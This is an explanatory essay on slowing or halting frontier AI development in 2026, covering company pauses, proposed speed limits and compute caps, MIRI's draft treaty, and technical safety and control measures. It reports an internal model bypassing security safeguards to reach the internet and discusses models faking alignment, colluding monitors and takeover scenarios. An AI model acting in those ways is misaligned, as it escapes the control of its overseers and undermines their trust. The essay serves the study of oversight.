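The first is for each frontier company to host embedded evaluators, who would check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei put this first because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can verify it. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and asked governments to require them to do the same.

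In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, so Amodei wants government support for some kinds of coordination. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, especially China's, while recognising that it would be hard to verify. He would keep export controls in place in the meantime.

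Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The next day he disagreed with Amodei on one point. He did not think companies had to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting work on shared standards, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He had said something similar in August, when he promised that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

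Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment. He had signed the 2023 letter, so the opinion was not new. He also had a business interest in good relations with Anthropic, which is a major customer for his data-centre capacity, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out.

### Five principles for a law

The September plan left the limits on progress undefined. Amodei returned to them on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

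1. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and it would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block internal training and use as well as public release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would restrict the use of new models to build their successors.
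5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The first three would slow a company only if someone found a problem, while the fourth would slow it even if no one did. The fifth is close to the original idea of a safety framework, but legally binding. A rule binding every company would also address the worry about rivals that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to halt, at least within the country that passed it.

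Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that complied with it could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. He still rejects a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

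### How a speed limit could work

Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, as Amodei points out, so a speed limit can't simply ban the use of AI in AI research. It has to draw a line somewhere between two extremes. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding.

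Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

A simplified example shows why this could matter. Suppose the first generation takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because better AI is doing the research. Ten generations then take

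6 + 3 + 1.5 + … ≈ 12 months.

If two months of waiting are added to each generation, and nothing else happens in that time, the same ten generations take 32 months, 12 of research and 20 of waiting. The wait makes the first generation only a third longer, but by the fifth, the research takes about 11 days and the wait is more than five times as long. The wait therefore slows the loop most when the loop would otherwise run fastest, which is presumably why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

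The example overstates the proposal's effect, because researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) therefore estimates a much smaller effect. The proposal's terms are also hard to define. A company might avoid the wait by training a series of models, none of them "significantly" better than the last. Anthropic's version of the rule lets staff use a new model immediately for safety and security, but safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. For instance, a better way of grading a model's work can make the model both more honest and more capable.

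OpenAI has proposed limiting capability itself, measured by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns probabilities to what might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

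A lower score means better prediction. On the test that OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. The model whose mathematical results impressed Pachocki scored about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 tokens. Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge at scores between 0.7 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

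Pachocki's proposal, published on 22 November, is that companies agree on a score they will not exceed until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This limit could also cover dangers that nobody thought of in advance, which ordinary capability thresholds do not. But Pachocki has not suggested a first limit, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he has not settled what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

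Perplexity is also a seriously incomplete measure because it describes a model after pretraining and misses what the model learns later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The limits would therefore need to use other measurements too, as Pachocki says they should.

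Another difficulty is that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, an objection that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Microsoft's AI chief. Laboratories divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Scoring per character would solve the first problem but not the second, since a model trained on more computer code will predict code better without being more capable in general.

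Regulators could instead try to measure the speed of progress directly. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommended that laboratories track how fast their software was improving, as an early warning that AI was accelerating research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one such measure, but an acceleration may show up only after it has happened. A waiting period is cruder than either measure, but an inspector could much more easily check whether a company had waited 60 days than whether its rate of progress had doubled.

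### What the companies have delayed

OpenAI was the first to slow down. It announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, it tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

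In another pause, in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if security and alignment were not good enough by then. The delay did not follow an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior team leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal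 systems. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company delayed the full internal deployment of one model. The internal delay is more relevant to preventing a takeover.

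All of these delays had happened or were under way by early December, but other measures were still promises. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei said the company "will adopt, as an experiment" this wait, but its first test may be months away because the next pretraining run has been postponed to January. He wants a law to require the 60 to 90 days and has not offered to observe them unilaterally. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that he calls all of Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

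OpenAI's position is similar. It has published its perplexity scores, which helps competitors judge how far ahead it is, but it has not committed itself to a limit. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* gives no figure for them. Altman had also said in September that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public that year because of safety concerns. Waiting meant little change to its plans, since its chief financial officer had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come in 2027 at the earliest.

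Anthropic has begun working with METR on embedded evaluators, but thezvi reports that the evaluators have less access than an employee would.

The completed delays show that companies can slow parts of their work without a law requiring it and still survive commercially. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. But each delay lasted only weeks, left other research running and ended when the company chose. The delays are much better evidence that a company will stop to fix a known problem than that it will give up a lead over competitors.

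### Too slow a slowdown, or the wrong people in charge

Some critics share Amodei's fears but think his remedy is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his earlier comparison of the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changes the 50 to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from the point of no return, the wait delays it by 6 × 14 = 84 days, generously assuming that nothing else advances in the meantime. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

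thezvi is more sympathetic. He supports independent audits of risk reports, agrees that federal law should leave states free to go further and welcomes the commitment to evaluators. He doubts that the proposals would bind a company that wanted to evade them. Risk reports would be easy to game, he argues, and Anthropic itself has written one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and kept another that it treats as the real one. The same goes for testing, since every major laboratory already tests its models and the difficulty is making a bad result count.

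thezvi also thinks Amodei has not made the case that the danger is manageable. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front of the field as part of a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because rivals have to match them. For instance, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. thezvi accepts that this works but points out that a company racing to build superintelligence also encourages others to race. He finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that it could not. Without that, the promise to stop is hard to rely on. He would like Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it.

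Other critics question companies' motives for proposing a slowdown. Scientific American reported that Anthropic called for an option to slow down in June, days after confidentially filing to go public, and that sceptics see such warnings as business strategy.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sincere but objects that the head of a company should not be setting the pace. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing. Karpf argues that the proposals all suit Anthropic, which wants governments to require its rivals to do the testing it already does, and that Anthropic can revise the proposals when they get in its way. He expects evaluators without government backing to be captured by the companies they watch, as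 the auditor Arthur Andersen was by Enron. He would rather see public bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm they do.

Karpf goes too far in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to require evaluators, and the November essay's proposals would let regulators block a training run and leave companies open to lawsuits. But no such law exists yet. In 2026 the companies decided when to pause, what to leave running and when their safeguards were good enough to start again, and a longer delay would still be their chief executives' decision.

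## Stopping work on superintelligence

Some researchers think a slower pace would only postpone the disaster. They believe no safeguard available to companies today would make superintelligence acceptable, so companies should stop trying to build it. The best-known advocates of this position are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a worldwide halt. The halt would have no end date and could last decades, whereas the 2023 open letter asked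 for a six-month pause.

### Why MIRI expects extinction

MIRI's *The Problem*, published in February 2025, explains why its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. A model gets its goals from training, and nobody can identify them by inspecting the finished network. MIRI expects them to be proxies, like the green arrows in Carlsmith's maze. Its own example is that natural selection shaped people for one simple target, passing on their genes, but they ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to good food and now leads them to junk food. A more precise reward would therefore not be enough, because evolution's target was already about as precise as a target can be.

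Capability, meanwhile, can grow without anyone understanding the result. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to beating every human player after three days of training. MIRI sees no reason for AI to stall at the level of the best scientists. It suggests picturing a superintelligence, at the very least, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work 10,000 times as fast as people. In one week they would do

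10,000 weeks ÷ 52 ≈ 190 years

of thinking. Slow experiments would hold them back, but MIRI expects them to find ways of needing fewer. If their goals left no place for people, they might remove us to prevent us from building a rival superintelligence, or kill us without trying, for instance if their factories made the Earth too hot to live on.

The last premise is that developers must succeed on what MIRI calls the "first critical try", because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

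The argument depends most on this premise. If it is false, developers could deal with bad goals and poor understanding by trial and error. The best objection to it is that developers will get many tries on systems too weak to take over but similar enough to learn from, and that those systems could also do much of the alignment research. In the discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that a three-year period with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely.

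MIRI replies that the early tries differ crucially from the critical one, because a system with no real chance of taking over has reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Similarly, giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching would not show you whether they can be trusted with great power. Researchers might develop a theory of how a system would act once it had the chance to take over, but they could test the theory fully only by giving it that chance, however long they had spent with weaker systems. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, adds that the book's takeover story deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much, to show that the argument does not need a sudden leap in ability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft agreement, worry about handing alignment research to AIs, because early systems may be too weak to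 solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to rely on.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats a clean record as proof of safety, and it is stronger now that models often recognise tests. But it does not justify MIRI's figure of 90%. Evidence from weaker systems can be useful without being conclusive, and if a training method kept working while models became far more capable, that would be some reason to expect it to work again. The claim that training will almost certainly produce the wrong goals also relies heavily on a comparison with evolution, but developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and change their methods partway through.

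But a chance of extinction well below 90% could still justify a halt. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance, a figure they attribute to many experts, and point out that society takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. Applying the commenter's threefold reduction to MIRI's own estimate would still leave a risk of about 30%.

### What companies and their employees should do

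MIRI addresses governments more than companies because it thinks a careful company that stops alone does nothing to prevent careless ones from going ahead. But its argument implies that a company should stop training more capable general-purpose models, and should not count on such models to work out how to make their successors safe. The company should also tell the public how dangerous its own researchers think the work is, and support a binding agreement that would stop its rivals too. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) expects companies to lobby against restraint instead, since their leaders tend to believe in advanced AI and expect to gain enormously from it.

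Under the draft agreement, a company that followed this advice could still earn revenue by running its existing models and building systems for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars. But it would lose its prospects of growth, and Barnett notes that investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

Employees can act before their company does. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 (Huamani, 2026), the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him asking other researchers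 whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

Researchers can do that without resigning, and some of Coxon's colleagues did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026).

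Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to say this. He told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before the shares would have vested, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. His post had over 115 million views by the next day. The journalists Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, quoted by Fortune, complained that he had described no specific wrongdoing that anyone could check or correct. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to later. The episode is good evidence of what some senior insiders believe, but it isn't evidence of misconduct.

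### How the draft agreement would work

Under the draft, each country that joined would promise not to develop superintelligence and not to let anyone in its territory do so. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each country would also give up work that brings superintelligence materially closer, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries might join later, and each member would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work.

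Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the drafters limit the amount of computing instead. They count floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that make up a training run:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
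| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical or self-driving systems |

A lower limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of a finished model, so that companies could not keep improving their existing models. The drafters set the main limit slightly below the computation used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By then, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4. The ban would rule out any new model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation or more. The drafters chose a low limit to leave room for error, and the head of the technical body could lower it further for 30 days without waiting for the Council.

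Any such limit gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²², and so escape oversight, after t years, where

3ᵗ = 10²⁴ ÷ 10²² = 100, so t ≈ 4.2.

Barnett gives estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, which would shorten this to about 13 months. The draft therefore also restricts research, including research on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and training one model across many scattered sites.

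The research restrictions would probably be the hardest part to enforce, because a few researchers with ordinary computers can work on a new idea without anyone noticing. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. This monitoring would seriously intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, and the drafters say they are not excited about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance but leaves open which research the parties should restrict.

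Chips are easier to track. Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared, monitored site. Private owners could keep their chips. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the lower training limit of 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A secret cluster of that size would therefore be of little use for a banned run. The drafters think intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 chips or more, but admit that clusters of under 100 might be quite difficult to detect. Inspectors could start tracking new chips at the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

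At the declared sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could use cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a model does. If inspectors could not verify what a site was doing, the site would have to switch its chips off.

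This arrangement lets existing models keep running partly because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. That reason was out of date a year later, when newer models were leading a sizeable share of Anthropic's research. Barnett argues that once models can substantially speed up AI research, inspectors must monitor how people use them, which is a far bigger job than monitoring training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because a country cannot prove to its rivals that it kept no copy.

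A country that suspected cheating could request an inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the whole Council must approve the request, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum under the draft. Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never joined. The drafters spell out this threat because they think a clear threat deters better. The Council could review an attack only after it had begun, which would be dangerous if one nuclear power had wrongly suspected another.

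A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The other countries would continue the halt until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest this might require alignment researchers to have a years-long record of success and to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Even then, they envisage a single, globally monitored project.

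### Aguirre's line between tools and rivals

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but he would decide which systems to ban by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes allowing systems that are strong in only one of these, such as a bot that bids in auctions by itself, a small language model, or AlphaGo. Systems that combine two would need much more careful management. He would ban any system that is strong in all three, because it could replace people and escape their control.

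Aguirre calls everything else "Tool AI" and thinks it could provide nearly all the benefits people hope for. Medical researchers could use powerful tools to find cures without a data centre full of artificial scientists. He accepts that some cures would come later and considers this a real drawback. But people could still get any further benefits of superintelligence after learning to build it safely, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent.

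If a tool does act alone, Aguirre wants its makers to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number. Ideally, they would prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always shut it down. When he wrote, such proofs worked only for short programs and simple properties, but he expected AI to help extend them.

Aguirre's rule targets the danger more directly than a computing limit does, but it is harder to apply, because experts may disagree about when an agent becomes too autonomous, while an inspector can count computing operations. The proposals can work together, and Aguirre assumes limits on computing too. Under MIRI's draft, a company in 2026 could probably keep the agents it already runs, with monitoring, but Aguirre's rule might require it to make them narrower or put people back in charge of each important decision.

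### Whether a halt is feasible

Advocates of a halt concede that governments do not yet have the will to agree to one. MIRI answers that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or public pressure could change that. Scher and colleagues add that a halt is in each country's own interest, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including its builders. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. But a leader who rejected the argument about alignment, and expected a superintelligence to obey whoever built it, would have a strong reason to cheat.

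MIRI's researchers disagree somewhat about how to stop work on superintelligence. The summary describes a gradual approach, in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI for certain attacks, then share information about their largest systems, test ways of checking on each other, and only later accept limits. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text written to accompany the book, advises against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

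Critics also doubt that countries could check one another's compliance. The drafters point to arms control, where American and Soviet inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's missile sites and an international agency still monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. But Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, writes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that such precedents prove only that people have done similar things "to some extent". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking and checking chips, covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may well be harder. A country outside the agreement might also go ahead anyway, but MIRI's governance team argues that the members would control the advanced chips, factories and cloud services it would need.

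Others object that a body able to track chips and researchers could be used for repression. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology.

A halt also becomes harder to arrange over time. Barnett thinks that improving algorithms and creating a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, and recommends less demanding steps that would keep a halt possible. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage companies to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying their own chips, and make developers report dangerous capabilities. None of these steps would stop anyone from building AI now, so people who reject MIRI's forecast can support them. The philosopher William MacAskill has criticised the book,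 but in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he denied opposing government monitoring of computing, and said that giving society more options seemed "just great".

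## Measures recommended at any pace of development

People who disagree about whether to stop or slow AI development can still agree on much of what a company should do this year. In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists 11 priorities on that basis. He looks for actions that help, or at least do little harm, according to many of the competing views. He then favours those that too few people are working on, relative to how much those actions could achieve.

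People who disagree about how fast AI should be developed all have reason to support protecting model weights against theft. A stolen model could keep running in a country that never agreed to stop, which matters to anyone who wants a worldwide halt, and theft would wipe out the lead that others want the United States to keep over China. Even people who think an AI takeover is far-fetched have reason to keep criminals away from a model that is good at hacking.

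About half of Todd's priorities directly concern companies, and the rest cover issues such as pandemics and the balance of power between countries. Todd doubts that an indefinite pause is feasible or even desirable, but he thinks one extra year could greatly reduce the risk if it came just as AI began to speed up its own development. He therefore wants people to work out now how a slowdown would operate, though planning for one would not commit anyone to it.

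Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar case earlier in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He preferred the word "playbook" because "plan" suggests that people will fail unless several unlikely things all go right, and he thought there was a fair chance of avoiding a takeover even if the safety field hardly grew. He therefore recommended four kinds of work, each of which could help if the others went badly: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is most relevant to his recommendation of a successful but careful AI company.

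Both lists assume that partial success is worth having. If five measures each removed a tenth of the remaining risk, independently of one another, together they would remove

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Someone who shares MIRI's view will expect much less from these measures, except as ways to buy time. A reduction in risk of that size is well worth the effort for anyone less certain of disaster.

### What experts endorsed in 2023

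Experts agreed on many such measures before any company had published a safety framework. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations to say what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks) should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them answered. They rated up to 50 practices on a scale from −2, for strong disagreement, to 2, for strong agreement. These had the highest and lowest average scores:

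| Most supported | Score | Least supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoid deploying models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 | Let other companies' researchers examine models | 0.7 |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.8 | Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
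| Hire outside teams to attack models | 1.8 | Notify the government before deployment | 0.9 |

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. Pausing development after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities scored 1.6. Company staff gave it a lower score than other respondents did (1.4 versus 1.9), but the sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

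This agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, probably favouring people they already knew of, and those who replied may have been keener than those who didn't. About half the respondents worked at AI companies. The researchers also suspect that the statements scored higher because they were short and abstract. Agreeing that a company should assess risks is much easier than agreeing on an assessment that would delay a particular launch.

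Priorities have also changed since the survey. Treating internal deployment as seriously as public release ranked 45th of the 50 practices, with a score of 1.0, but three years later the worst incidents had begun with agents inside the companies. Whistleblower protection was not among the 50 practices and is mentioned only because a respondent suggested it. The survey is good evidence that basic testing and outside audits have long been uncontroversial among specialists, but weak evidence of what they would prioritize today.

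### Training an aligned model

Alignment research tries to prevent the first step toward takeover, in which training gives a model the wrong goal. Google DeepMind has published one of the most detailed approaches of any company, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which Shah and colleagues thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. They call the paper a research agenda and say that many of its problems are unsolved.

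People cannot reward an AI's good work if they cannot recognise it. A person watching AlphaGo may be unable to tell a brilliant move from a blunder. Google DeepMind hopes to use AI to help people judge AI's work. In one method, called debate, two copies of a model each try to point out flaws in the other's answers. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other has a reason to find and explain it, and the human judge can then mark the answer down.

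Even a good judge is not enough if training covers too few situations. The company would therefore search for cases where the model behaves badly and add them to its training. In Carlsmith's maze, the company would move the green arrow away from the exit during training, so that following arrows no longer earned reward.

Karnofsky thinks modest progress on methods like debate might be enough for the first systems with roughly human abilities. If a model has few chances to score well by deceiving its supervisors, it may learn to do what they intend. But people can be consistently wrong even about simple questions, and two copies of one model may share a blind spot. A company also can't easily show that its training covered enough situations.

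Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could help catch flawed models that pass their tests. Researchers would like to use it to detect a model that only appears aligned, or to check whether a model's explanation of an answer matches how it reached that answer. In 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that the field was too young for either. Karnofsky thinks even one striking result would be valuable because it would give companies and governments a much stronger reason to adopt strict standards. For example, researchers might find that a model that seemed to have stopped misbehaving during training was still checking every situation for a chance to misbehave unseen.

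Todd wants far more of this work done before AI development accelerates, because the AI systems in use by then will help build and align their successors. He estimates that thousands of people work full-time on his priorities, and more than 100,000 on making AI more capable. He and Karnofsky hope that AI systems will eventually do much of the safety research. Google DeepMind agrees that companies should automate it where they can, but treats automation as a way to speed up the research and not as its main goal.

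### Planning for a model that turns out misaligned

Google DeepMind's second line of defence is designed to work even if the first fails. The company would treat its own model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access, logging its actions, isolating the systems it works in and monitoring for suspicious behaviour. An AI agent often has a narrower job than an employee, so the company can tailor its permissions more closely. These measures are meant to stop a misaligned model from gathering resources or tampering with its successor.

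A team tests the defences by prompting or training a model to attempt a stand-in for real harm and seeing how far it gets. This can reveal weak defences, but stopping the model is reassuring only if it tried as hard and as cleverly as a truly misaligned model would.

Shah and colleagues describe four arguments that a company might eventually make in a safety case:

- The model is unable to cause severe harm, even if it tries.
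- The company would notice a harmful act and stop it in time.
- The training gave the model good reason to adopt the intended goal.
- Researchers understand the model well enough to know that it will act safely.

They thought the first argument was suitable for the models of 2025 but might soon stop working, and Anthropic's later difficulties with its sabotage reports suggest they were right. The second fails if the AI systems monitoring the model are also misaligned and cover for it. The third has the problem of untested situations, and they considered the fourth a long way off. A company that can no longer use the first argument therefore has to rely heavily on the second, which assumes the model may be hostile.

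Using several defences makes sense because none is reliable enough alone, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains. The benefit depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a single shared cause, such as a model clever enough to fool every overseer. There is then a 5% chance that this cause makes all three safeguards fail at once, so the total risk is about 5%, fifty times higher than if they failed independently. A fourth safeguard that the same model could fool would hardly help. The company would do better to add one that works however persuasive the model is, such as never connecting the model to the systems that train its successor.

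The approach also depends on AI improving without sudden large leaps. Google DeepMind accepts that progress may become very fast, but expects each model to resemble the last closely enough for researchers to find their mistakes as they go. The paper leaves the new dangers of superintelligence for later work. So it is a serious plan for the next few generations of models, but it doesn't address MIRI's worry about the first system that could take over.

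### Protecting the weights

Weight security is meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model and to stop the model from copying itself beyond its developer's control. The main method is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights on their own. Researchers still need to train and run the model, so the company builds tools that let them do this without direct access to the weights, then concentrates on defending those tools. It can also require two people to approve critical changes, which protects against a single corrupt or careless employee.

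Companies accept the need for weight security in principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as a shared component of the 12 developers' policies it compares. But Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the industry's security is probably not good enough to protect its most powerful models. They say these models, which a company may use privately for months before release, are prime targets for foreign governments. AI is also making attacks easier. Todd notes that Anthropic's Mythos model found a software vulnerability that had survived 27 years of human review.

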